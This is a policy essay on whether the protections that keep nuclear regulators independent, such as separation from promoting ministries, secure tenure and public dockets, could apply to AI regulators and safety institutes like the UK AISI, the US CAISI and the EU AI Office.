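# Applying nuclear regulator independence to AI regulators and AI safety institutes

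## Nuclear regulator independence and the AI bodies it could be applied to

Nuclear safety regulators are government bodies that license and inspect reactors and can order them to shut down. In the US, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this for civilian reactors. Regulators' decisions can cost power companies a great deal of money and may be inconvenient for a government that wants more nuclear electricity. Countries with nuclear power have therefore built up legal and financial protections against interference in these decisions.

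Governments now face a comparable problem with advanced AI. A small number of companies build the most capable models, ministries want the industry to grow, and the public bodies that test the models are new and mostly lack legal powers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for guidance on AI. Much of this literature concerns arms races, treaties and the early history of the bomb, but one group of works deals with domestic safety regulation. Regulator independence is a narrow and fairly practical part of that last subject, concerned with which protections for nuclear regulators would also protect a body that oversees AI.

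### Independence and capture

Regulatory independence is a regulator's ability to reach and act on safety judgements without undue pressure from industry, promoters or politicians. A regulator must still talk to the companies it oversees and answer to a legislature, and neither compromises its independence. The OECD guide *Creating a Culture of Independence* compares regulators to referees, since both must be objective, impartial, consistent and free from conflicts of interest while dealing with groups that have strong reasons to pressure them.

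Independence can be formal or actual. Formal independence is what the law provides, such as a statute that makes the regulator a separate agency or stops a minister from dismissing its head at will. Actual independence shows in what the regulator decides and publishes, such as whether it ever refuses a licence or releases a finding that embarrasses the government. A body can have one without the other. A regulator with an excellent statute may still defer to industry year after year, and a unit inside a ministry may publish unwelcome results for as long as its ministers tolerate them. The OECD accordingly treats independence as a mix of "de jure and de facto elements" that a regulator has to keep working at. Similarly, *Independence in Regulatory Decision Making* (2003), by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, recommends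 putting the basic principles in law first and then introducing systematic quality management of the regulator's work.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (2007) drew a legal distinction between institutional independence, which concerns the standing of the body as a whole, and adjudicative independence, which concerns how its members decide cases. Both are meant to keep decisions impartial.

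Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the interests of the industry it regulates instead of the public's. In the classic account, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms welcome strict rules, such as licensing requirements, because they keep competitors out. Later scholars extended the idea to rules that are too weak or missing. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adopts, is broader still, covering any process by which special interests affect state intervention. The paper argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology moves fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and those firms know far more than officials do. Policymakers who recognise that they lack knowledge consult experts, who often work for the companies.

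Groups other than AI companies could also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists universities, the healthcare industry, lawyers, media companies and other groups whose economic interests AI threatens. These groups would have reason to press a central AI regulator, presumably for tighter rules. A regulator can also lose its independence without being captured, as when a minister overrules it for electoral reasons and no company is involved.

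### The international norm and the six levers

The binding norm for nuclear regulators is Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in Vienna on 17 June 1994 (Centre for International Law, *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety*, 1994). It requires each state to give its regulatory body adequate authority, competence, money and staff, and to ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy (text published by the IFRC, 2020).

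The IAEA's safety standard, GSR Part 1, goes a little further than the Convention. Its Requirement 4 is that governments ensure the regulator is effectively independent in its safety decisions and functionally separate from any body whose responsibilities or interests could unduly influence it. Unlike the Convention, the standard does not by itself bind states. Under Article 8 of the Convention, each country chooses its own means of separation, and practice varies a good deal.

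The means fall into six groups, here called levers. Each counters a different pressure.

- Separation places the regulator outside the ministry or agency that promotes the industry, as Congress did when it split the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It counters pressure from promoters to let projects through.
- Tenure gives the regulator's heads fixed terms, often with for-cause removal protection, a rule that allows dismissal only for stated faults such as neglect of duty. It counters the threat of dismissal over an unwelcome decision.
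- Funding rules, such as a compulsory levy on licence holders, counter the threat of a budget cut.
- Expertise, in the regulator's own staff or in a technical support organisation that supplies it with analysis, counters dependence on what the industry chooses to tell it.
- Employment rules, including cooling-off periods before an official may join a regulated company, counter the temptation to please a future employer.
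- Openness, chiefly through a docket (the public file of applications, analyses and decisions in a case), counters pressure that works only in private.

According to the IAEA's *Communication and Consultation with Interested Parties by the Regulatory Body*, transparency also lets a regulator demonstrate that its judgements are its own. Transparency does more than any other measure to make a regulator's actual independence visible to outsiders.

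Not all regulators use all of these levers. The OECD found that over half of the regulators it examined placed no restrictions on what professional staff did before or after working there. Separation and tenure mainly protect a regulator from pressure by the rest of the government, while expertise and employment rules mainly protect it from pressure by companies. Funding rules have to do both, since whoever pays may expect something in return. This distinction matters for AI because most of the evidence about pressure on AI policy concerns companies.

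### How companies influence AI policy in the United States

The most detailed evidence comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry influence brought about through an identifiable mechanism. A bad policy that no company sought does not count, and neither does lobbying that leads to a good one. The paper lists 15 mechanisms of influence.

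Kevin Wei, the first author, carried out 17 semi-structured interviews online in January and February 2024, of 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and other researchers, people from American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four experts from EU or UK civil society. The team did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI models at the time. Interviewees first described the goals of AI regulation and what various companies wanted from it. Wei then showed them a table of channels and asked what was missing and which channels mattered most at the time. Two other team members coded the transcripts independently.

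Here are the counts, with the levers that could plausibly reach each channel.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) | Lever that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Frame the problems, metrics and default rules | 15 | Expertise and openness, in part |
| Advocacy | Lobby and meet policymakers | 13 | Openness, for meetings with the agency |
| Academic capture | Fund and steer researchers | 10 | None |
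| Information management | Withhold or select what officials see | 9 | Expertise, in part |
| Status | Draw on officials' deference to technical or social standing | 7 | None |
| Media capture | Influence journalists and outlets | 7 | None |
| Donations and gifts | Give to campaigns, officials or their staff | 4 | Employment rules, for gifts to agency staff |
| Revolving door | Hire officials, or send staff into government | 3–6 | Employment rules |
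| Relationship networks | Use personal ties | 3–6 | None |
| Group identity | Appeal to a shared party or nation | 3–6 | None |
| Private regulator capture | Influence auditors and standards bodies | 3–6 | Funding, if the rules cover those bodies |
| Public relations | Sway public opinion | 3–6 | None |
| Procedural obstruction | Stall committees or sue repeatedly | 1 | None |
| Information overload | Flood officials with submissions | 1 | Expertise, in part |
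| Private threats | Threaten officials with lawsuits or other harm | 0 | Tenure, for threats to an official's post |

Seven of the fifteen channels, including three of the six that experts raised most often, are not addressed by any structural lever. The position on advocacy is worse than it appears in the table, because the interviewees worried mostly about lobbying of legislators, which would never be recorded in an agency's docket.

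Companies can shape which questions academics study, a problem known as academic capture, because they fund university laboratories and control the computing power that research on large models needs. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) adds that technology companies restrict access to data needed for policymaking, and that the norms for disclosing industry funding are lenient. A regulator that hires its own specialists will draw many of them from this field, so its staff may be independent of any particular company but trained on research that the industry influenced.

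Influence through status is even harder to counter. One interviewee described executives who dismiss outside experts as out of date and insist that only people who build AI understand it. Officials may also enjoy the company of a famous chief executive. Wei and colleagues report that many interviewees thought targeted remedies for this kind of cultural influence were largely unworkable. Their own suggestions are modest, and consist of recruiting policymakers from more varied backgrounds and making them aware of the problem.

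Separation and tenure can still be useful for AI, although separation appears nowhere in the table and tenure only once. The study covers influence by companies, and separation and tenure act one step later. If a company persuades a president to remove an official, the persuasion counts as advocacy, but a removal rule can still block the removal. The study doesn't cover pressure that starts with the politicians themselves.

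The researchers' examples of captured governance structures include an agency without enough money to enforce its rules and an agency with a dual mandate that fulfils only half of it. The nuclear model's funding rules and separation exist to prevent these outcomes. No interviewee thought companies were seeking capture in these ways at the time, which appears to weaken the case for the nuclear model. Timing is the most likely explanation for this finding. In early 2024 no authority in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so there were few enforcement budgets to restrict or mandates to divide. Several interviewees expected the revolving door to speed up once rules existed, and one compared AI to the nuclear energy industry of the 1950s, when few credible experts worked outside the industry.

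The counts show how many experts called a channel important when given a list, not how much influence passes through it. The sample was small and not random. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured, and most of those who worried about capture feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of regulation to hinder competitors, which was Stigler's original concern. Still, the emphasis on framing is supported by the AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, which maps documented instances of industry interference. It found "narrative capture" among the most prevalent forms, with the claim that regulation stifles innovation as a leading example.

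### Regulators, safety institutes and private evaluators

A lever can only protect a body that has something to decide, and AI oversight bodies differ widely in what they may do.

Some AI bodies are full regulators, with legal powers to demand information, order changes or impose fines, and these most closely resemble nuclear regulators. The clearest example is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

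AI safety institutes are government bodies that test and study advanced AI, usually without power to issue orders. The UK created the first, which grew out of an earlier government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced it in November 2023 in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Its main tasks were to evaluate advanced models, carry out safety research and share information. The paper described the institute as "not a regulator". It would not certify any system as safe and would hold no responsibility for decisions to release one. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI remains part of the same department, has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading models before their public release. The founding paper promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", but this phrase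 does not address independence from ministers.

The American counterpart has changed its name twice. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency within the Department of Commerce. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported. In autumn 2026, an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The body is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super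 Intelligence (CAISSI).

Throughout these changes, CAISSI has stayed in NIST and has had no regulatory powers. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, presented the lack of powers as a strength. In a public interview transcribed in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), she said "we're not a regulatory organization" and explained that it needed to stay nimble in a fast-changing field. She also stressed that companies had good reason to cooperate, since an accident would hold back the whole industry. CAISSI still depends on that cooperation because it tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government. It also has the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

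The remaining bodies are private evaluators, which are companies and nonprofit groups, such as METR in California, that test models by agreement with developers or audit them for a fee. They have no public authority. When the UK set up its institute, the department counted only a few private organisations able to evaluate the most advanced systems. It noted that AI companies did most of this testing internally and that outsiders could not verify the results. Wei and colleagues warn that companies can capture private auditors much as they can capture government agencies, partly because auditors may depend on the firms they assess and partly because they move in the same circles.

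The definition of independence needs some adjustment for the last two kinds of body. AISI and CAISI don't grant licences, but they decide which models to test and for which dangers, how to word a finding, and whether to publish it. Pressure on a safety institute will fall on those choices, and it will be harder to detect than pressure on a licensing decision because there is no public record of a test that never took place.

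### What it takes to transfer a lever

Proposals to copy a nuclear device for AI rest on an argument with three premises, though their supporters seldom spell all of them out:

1. The lever blocked a particular pressure in nuclear regulation.
2. The same pressure exists in AI.
3. The conditions that made the lever work in nuclear regulation also hold in AI.

If all three are true, there is good reason to expect the lever to work for AI, but no guarantee. Hatz's review helps explain why the standard should be this high. Nuclear history can supply concepts, warnings and bold ideas for AI policy even where the two technologies differ a great deal, but Hatz notes that transferring a policy directly requires a closer similarity.

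If the first premise is false, the lever did little even in nuclear regulation, and its reputation rests more on its being written into law than on any decision it protected. This is difficult to check because a country may adopt several levers at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. If the second premise is false, the lever would do no harm but would guard against a problem that AI oversight does not have. The third premise is the easiest to overlook, because people tend to stop noticing what a lever depends on once it has worked for decades. If this premise is false, the lever may even backfire, but finding the missing condition would also show what has to change before the lever could work.

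The six levers should be tested separately against these premises, because each counters a different pressure and relies on different conditions. For separation, the first premise depends on whether splitting the promoters from the regulators changed the regulators' decisions. The second depends on whether the departments that house AISI and CAISI press them to favour the industry. The third raises a difficulty that reactor regulators do not have. A reactor operator that shut out inspectors could lose its licence, whereas AISI has no power to refuse a release and sees models before launch because companies agree to show them. If Parliament moved AISI out of its department, it would be more independent of ministers who want wider adoption of AI, but it would still need the companies' consent to do its job.

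## Separating oversight from the ministries that promote the industry

### The split of the US Atomic Energy Commission

For the first twenty years of civilian nuclear power in the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both developed reactors and decided whether they were safe to run. It paid for research into new designs, owned the laboratories that did much of the work and issued the licences. Its leaders tried to manage this conflict of interest internally. In 1961 they put development under a General Manager and regulation under a Director of Regulation, and in 1963 they moved the two groups to different sites. Both groups still answered to the same commissioners, and in 1973 the AEC itself asked for the two functions to be separated by law.

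By then the AEC's regulators had far fewer resources than the side of the agency that promoted nuclear power. According to *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill, regulation received $9 million of the $239 million budgeted for civilian reactor development and regulation in 1969, less than 4%. Its share had risen to 14% by 1974, but the number of plants running, under construction or planned had more than doubled over the same period. The same report lists one laboratory for the regulators, worth $1.7 million, while the AEC's technical facilities as a whole were worth $9.7 billion.

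The Nixon administration's original bill would have moved development to a new agency, the Energy Research and Development Administration, and left the regulators largely unchanged except for a new name. The regulators would have had to rely on the development agency's staff or outside contractors for safety research. The committee thought this would leave the separation incomplete, because the people who studied reactor safety would still work for the people who built reactors. It gave the regulator its own research office and guaranteed its staff access to the development agency's information and facilities.

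Congress kept the research office in the final law, the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, which abolished the AEC and created the NRC. The law also requires other federal agencies to do research that the NRC considers necessary, at the NRC's expense. The development agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

It is hard to tell how much the split changed the regulators' decisions. The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory staff, and the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's practices. Three former NRC chairs credit the agency with 50 years in which radiation from civilian reactors killed nobody (Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve, 2025, *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator*). That record also reflects reactor design and the safety rules that followed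 Three Mile Island and Fukushima, so we can't tell from it how much separation contributed.

### NISA and the Fukushima accident

Japan kept its regulator inside the ministry that promoted the industry for much longer. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which drove nuclear policy. According to World Nuclear News' *New Japanese regulator takes over*, a Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office oversaw NISA, providing a second check from outside the ministry. Japan had also joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety in the 1990s and so accepted its requirement of effective separation.

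In March 2011 a tsunami flooded Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed a ten-member commission to investigate, which held 900 hours of hearings (Nuclear Engineering International, *A manmade accident*). The commission concluded that the accident was "manmade" and that its root causes lay in the organisational and regulatory system more than in any individual's competence (reproduced in beSpacific, *Report*). It described the relationship between NISA, the nuclear regulator, and TEPCO, the plant's operator, as regulatory capture. It called the regulators' independence from politicians, the ministries promoting nuclear power and the operators "a mockery" (quoted in BBC, *Fukushima report*).

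The commission traced this to particular decisions. TEPCO had known since 2006 that a flood could cut off all power to the plant (a station blackout). According to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'*, NISA never told the company to prepare for severe flooding, and it told all operators they did not need to plan for a blackout. NISA recommended some improvements but did not require them, and TEPCO did not make them.

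NISA's place in METI was only part of the problem. The commission also found that the regulators lacked expertise, and that TEPCO used its close relationship with them to weaken the rules. A separate agency with the same staff and the same dependence on TEPCO's knowledge could have made the same mistakes.

In 2012 the Diet moved nuclear oversight to the Ministry of the Environment, which was not responsible for promoting the nuclear industry. It replaced both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with a five-member body, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The NRA has the final say on technical questions about nuclear plants, according to Japan Today's *Law to create new nuclear regulatory agency enacted in Diet*. Its founding Act, which the NRA publishes in English, makes it an "external organ" of the ministry and requires its members to exercise their authority independently on the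 basis of their own expertise.

The evidence that regulatory decisions changed is stronger for Japan than for the United States. In November 2024 the NRA refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the building. This was its first refusal under the safety standards adopted after Fukushima. However, the Diet had changed several things at once, including the regulator's leadership structure and the safety rules, and the accident had turned much of the public against nuclear power. Separation probably helped, but nobody can say how much of the change it explains.

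### Separation on paper, in budget and in reporting line

A regulator can be separate from the ministries that promote its industry in one respect and tied to them in others. It is legally separate if the law makes it a distinct body with its own powers. Its budget is separate if those ministries do not decide how much money it gets. Its reporting line is separate if its staff do not take instructions from those ministries or need their approval to act.

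After 1963, the AEC's regulators had their own director and site, but they shared a budget and commissioners with the developers. NISA had its own name but remained inside METI. The NRC of 1975 had a much stronger legal position, although presidents still controlled its budget requests. Since 2025, the NRC's reporting line has changed while its legal form has stayed the same.

President Trump made the changes through executive orders. In February 2025, "Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies" brought the regulatory work of the NRC and other independent agencies under White House review, so the NRC must now send significant rules to the White House before publishing them. In May, "Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission" set deadlines for licensing decisions and required the NRC to review all its regulations. The orders also required it to consult the Departments of Defense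 and Energy about radiation limits. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* objects that neither department has relevant experience and that both have reasons to speed up AI adoption, which needs large amounts of electricity.

Other orders signed that May allow companies to build power reactors on those two departments' land without NRC review. The Department of Energy can therefore promote the technology and also approve reactors on its own sites, the arrangement Congress ended in 1974. None of this required Congress to amend the NRC's statute, under which the NRC is still an "independent regulatory commission".

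The former chairs regard these orders as a serious threat. Burns and colleagues argue that White House review lets politics into technical decisions, and that fixed deadlines take no account of designs with new safety problems. They add that other countries treat an American licence as a sign of quality, so American reactor companies would lose sales if foreign buyers thought the NRC had cut corners. They see the White House's unexplained dismissal of a commissioner in June 2025 as part of the same change.

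Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, argues in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the NRC was never wholly independent of the president or Congress, and that Congress intended this. Presidents choose the commissioners, sometimes to make the rules stricter or looser. The White House approves the NRC's budget requests, and Congress once forced the agency to revoke a policy on very low radiation risks. Stein also thinks the commissioners have been too slow. Since 2019 they have taken an average of 270 days over votes that their own procedures say should take at most 60.

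Stein places more weight on independence inside the agency. The NRC's staff evaluate an application first, an expert committee gives its own view in public, and the commissioners then decide. Only the commissioners, not the president, can issue a licence. On this view, a president may have considerable influence over nuclear policy as long as nobody interferes with the technical work.

Both sides want the NRC to be independent of the industry but disagree mainly about its independence from the president. Stein is right about the history, but most of the older forms of influence affected particular decisions only indirectly. A president who appoints a commissioner can't be sure how that person will vote on a reactor three years later, whereas a White House office that reviews a draft rule can ask for changes to its text. Stein also says the NRC must be able to resist pressure to approve a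 project before its safety evaluation is complete, and a fixed deadline can create that pressure. The internal protections he describes are a good reason not to treat the NRC as already captured, but they depend on leaders willing to use them.

The NRC's priorities appear to have shifted. In *Are pro-nuclear politics a threat to public safety?*, the journalist Fairley reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has described his goals as "Licences are issued. Shovels go in the ground," followed by safe and secure construction. Fairley, who interviewed past and present regulators, considers this a promotional stance. A regulator may reasonably want to work faster, but if its chairman measures success by the number of reactors under construction, each licence it refuses will look like a failure.

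### Where the AI bodies sit

The seven main AI oversight bodies in the table all belong to, or depend on, a department that also promotes AI or the wider technology industry, so none has the kind of separation that Congress gave the NRC in 1974.

| Body | Where it sits | The host's promotional role |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Supports the technology sector and wider use of AI |
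| US CAISSI | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Department of Commerce | Promotes American business and exports |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT | Funds European AI research and adoption |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under METI | Runs industrial policy |
| South Korea AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the Ministry of Science and ICT | Develops and funds AI technology |
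| IndiaAI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission, under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Subsidises computing power for AI developers |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Supports industrial growth and AI adoption |

Japan's AI safety institute answers, through its host agency, to METI, the ministry that housed the nuclear regulator NISA. The comparison is limited because the institute writes guidance and does research rather than licensing reactors, as NISA did. But the Diet moved nuclear oversight out of METI because of the ministry's interest in the nuclear industry, and METI has a similar interest in AI.

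Of the bodies in the table, the EU AI Office is most like the old AEC, because it regulates AI companies and also has staff who work on AI innovation and adoption. It also needs separation the most, because it makes binding decisions about companies that its own department wants to succeed.

The EU AI Act is more explicit about the national authorities that enforce other parts of it. Article 70 requires them to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and governments to give them enough money and expert staff. The independence clause covers how an authority behaves but, unlike the Convention on Nuclear Safety, does not require it to be separate from ministries that promote the industry. Spain's AI agency, for example, is attached to the ministry for digital transformation, which also promotes AI. The clause is also weaker than EU data protection law, under which national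 authorities must have "complete independence".

Enforcement of the clause has hardly begun. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that 14 of the 27 member states had not named any authority by the relevant deadline, and that the EU has since postponed key obligations under the Act through the Digital Omnibus package. Until a government appoints an authority, it is not possible to observe whether it will interfere with that authority's work.

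South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and gave the country's AI safety institute a basis in law, although the science ministry remains in charge of it. Britain's AISI still has no such basis. Ministers created it without legislation, and Rost points out that they changed its mandate twice in its first 15 months. They narrowed its work towards national security and left bias and discrimination out of its scope.

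Ministers can reasonably decide which risks a public body should study, since voters can hold them responsible for the choice. It would not be reasonable for them to alter a finding or stop its publication. The changes to AISI's mandate show that its host department can redirect its work quickly, but not that the department has pressed it to favour AI companies.

### CAISSI's informal line to the White House

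The largest change of 2026 took place in the United States, much of it without a formal decision. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to a report by The Information. In June, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

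The centre's formal reporting line did not change. When its director resigned in July, the head of its parent institute became acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October, however, Reuters described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made.

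ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP cited two anonymous former government officials who knew of the discussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

Critics told the agency that the White House might politicise judgements on cybersecurity and biological weapons. They also feared that officials would change or play down findings to please technology companies. Others thought that moving CAISI closer to the president could raise its profile and perhaps its budget, which is about an eighth of AISI's.

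Both arguments have some merit. The pause in publication is the best evidence for the critics, because a testing centre that can't publish has lost much of its public value. The pause began in June, while CAISI was formally in Commerce, so the department did not protect the reports. But White House officials were already helping to manage the centre, and it is unclear which part of the government wanted the pause. So far, the public evidence is of withheld reports, not altered findings.

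Britain's experience gives some support to the case for keeping a safety institute close to government. The director of its AI Security Institute used to advise the prime minister on AI, and the institute lists the backing of the prime minister's office among its advantages, along with long-term funding and priority access to public supercomputers. It has continued to publish its evaluations. A safety institute can therefore be close to the head of government and still inform the public, at least while the government wants it to.

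CAISSI's link to the White House is less secure because it is informal. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described in June how influence over AI policy was shifting as two of the president's main advisers stepped back or prepared to leave. Any prominence CAISSI gains through personal connections could disappear when the officials involved change jobs. An informal reporting line also makes responsibility harder to trace. If someone weakened a finding, Congress could question the acting director, who might not have made the decision.

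The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, outsiders can't compare CAISSI's formal role with what its staff are doing.

### Should the safety institutes leave their departments?

A body that cannot issue orders may not need to be separate from the ministry that promotes the industry. A minister who dislikes AISI's advice can ignore it, and so has less reason to interfere than a minister facing a refused reactor licence. A new agency would also need its own offices, lawyers and security arrangements, and a small team might spend a year on these instead of testing models.

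A published finding can cause more trouble than this argument assumes. If a government institute reports that a new model can help people attack computer networks, the company may have to delay its launch, and ministers may have to explain why they allowed it. The institute's influence comes almost entirely from such findings, so an official who can suppress them has as much control over the institute as an official who can overrule licensing decisions has over a nuclear regulator.

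The 1974 debate supports this point. The Senate committee wanted separation for the researchers as well as for the people who issued licences, even though the researchers made no licensing decisions. Safety institutes do a similar job for the governments they advise. However, a government could protect an institute's choices about testing and publication by law without moving the institute out of its ministry. For example, it could let the institute's director publish without a minister's approval, with a narrow exception for dangerous details.

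Host departments may also help institutes gain access to models and recruit staff. AISI has early access to leading models and has hired technical staff from industry, universities and nonprofit laboratories. It attributes its appeal to having the authority of government and the speed of a private company. Some of this probably does not depend on the department. Companies may cooperate because AISI is part of the state and has links to the security services, and a separate public body could keep both. However, a company that now cooperates partly to stay on good terms with ministers might be less helpful to an agency that ministers did not control. Rost notes that nobody has to tell Parliament when a company refuses access.

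Congress addressed a similar problem in 1974 by giving the NRC a legal claim on other agencies' research. A law that made AISI independent could likewise guarantee its use of public supercomputers and classified information. Parliament can assign these resources without AI companies' consent because they belong to the government, but access to the companies' own models would need separate legislation.

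Separating oversight from promotion helps least when the whole government promotes the industry. The White House told the Associated Press that the president would ensure continued American leadership in AI, and Commerce has the same aim, so moving CAISI from Commerce to the White House would still leave it under a promoter of the industry. The NRC's separation from the Department of Energy has likewise helped little when the president himself wants more reactors quickly. Japan's reform relied on finding a ministry with no stake in nuclear power, and it followed an accident that had made safety a political priority. Most ministries have a stake in AI because they hope to use it in their own work.

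An advisory body, unlike a regulator, can work for the legislature. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates federal programmes for Congress and publishes its findings without needing the president's consent. The GAO can't take on executive powers, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give them to an official it can remove. This restriction would hinder a testing body like CAISI less than a licensing agency.

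A body under the legislature would still face political pressure, since the party that controls Congress might also favour the industry. It would also be further from the intelligence agencies, whose knowledge matters for tests of cyber and biological risks. A government could instead keep one testing team close to its security officials and fund a second under the legislature to check and publish results. The second team would need its own access to the models, because otherwise it could only review what the first team chose to share.

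## Protecting the heads of an oversight body from dismissal

Moving a regulator out of a ministry that promotes the industry does little good if a president or minister can dismiss its head over an unwelcome decision. Nuclear regulators have therefore relied on secure tenure as well as separation from such ministries. In the United States, protection from dismissal failed in practice in June 2025, and a year later the Supreme Court removed most of its legal basis.

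### How the NRC's appointment rules were meant to work

Five commissioners run the NRC. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and each serves a five-year term, with one term ending every 30 June. No more than three commissioners may belong to the same party. The NRC's statute allows the president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office.

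If nobody resigns or is dismissed, and one seat falls vacant each June, a president who takes office in January fills four of the five seats in a four-year term. The president's appointees become a majority when the third one arrives, almost two and a half years into the term. A predecessor's appointee holds the fifth seat until after the next election.

The party cap adds a second limit. In the table, the president inherits two commissioners from their own party and three from the other, and appoints members of their own party whenever the law allows. The other party holds the seats that expire in years 1 and 3, and the president's party holds those that expire in years 2 and 4.

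| After the vacancy in | Seats this president has filled | President's party, without a cap | President's party, with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Year 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Year 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Year 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Year 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The cap limits the president's party to three of the five seats. Without it, that party would hold four seats by the third year and all five early in a second term. Commissioners in the other seats can still read the staff's analysis and publicly dissent, even if they lose every vote. The cap doesn't delay a change of control, because the president's party has its majority after the first vacancy.

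Commissioners from outside the president's party need not belong to the rival party. Geiger (2026), in *The transformation of the NRC*, counts 7 Independents among the 42 people who have served as commissioners, though the last of them joined in 2014. He also shows that turnover has been faster than the example assumes. Eight of the ten commissioners who have left since 2010 did so before their terms ended, and each early departure gave a president an extra seat to fill.

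The rules never protected the chairman, who is the agency's chief executive and spokesman, from losing that post. The president picks the chairman from among the commissioners and can choose a different one at any time. New presidents did so early in their terms in 1981, 2009, 2017 and 2025, and each time the former chairman stayed on as a commissioner with a vote.

Secure tenure can also keep a bad commissioner in office. In 2011, four commissioners wrote to President Obama's chief of staff to complain that the chairman, Gregory Jaczko, was intimidating the staff. According to Stein, the White House quietly pressed him to resign instead of demoting or removing him, and the problem lasted another seven months. The law allowed the president to remove him for a stated fault, so politics seems to have protected Jaczko more than the statute did.

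### The dismissal of Christopher Hanson

No president dismissed a commissioner in the NRC's first fifty years. The first dismissal came on Friday 13 June 2025, when the White House personnel office sent Christopher Hanson a short email terminating his position immediately. Hanson, a Democrat, saw it the following Monday, according to *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho 2026). President Trump had first appointed him in 2020, President Biden had reappointed him in 2024, and his term ran until 2029.

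The email gave no reason. A White House spokeswoman later told NPR that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction", and that the president reserved the right to remove people in his own executive branch (NPR, *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). She did not allege inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Hanson said the president had fired him without cause. Camacho notes that Hanson had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce, while ProPublica links the dismissal to his remarks about the agency's independence.

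The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that wants more reactors built, called the removal arbitrary and warned that the regulatory uncertainty could delay new plants.

Hanson's dismissal allowed Republicans to gain a majority in 2025, which expiring terms alone would not have done. Democrats held three of the five seats when Trump took office. The only term that ended in 2025 belonged to David Wright, a Republican, so a Republican majority depended on filling a Democrat's seat such as Hanson's. By the end of the year the Senate had confirmed two new Republicans, Ho Nieh and Douglas Weaver, giving the party a three-to-two majority that still complied with the party cap.

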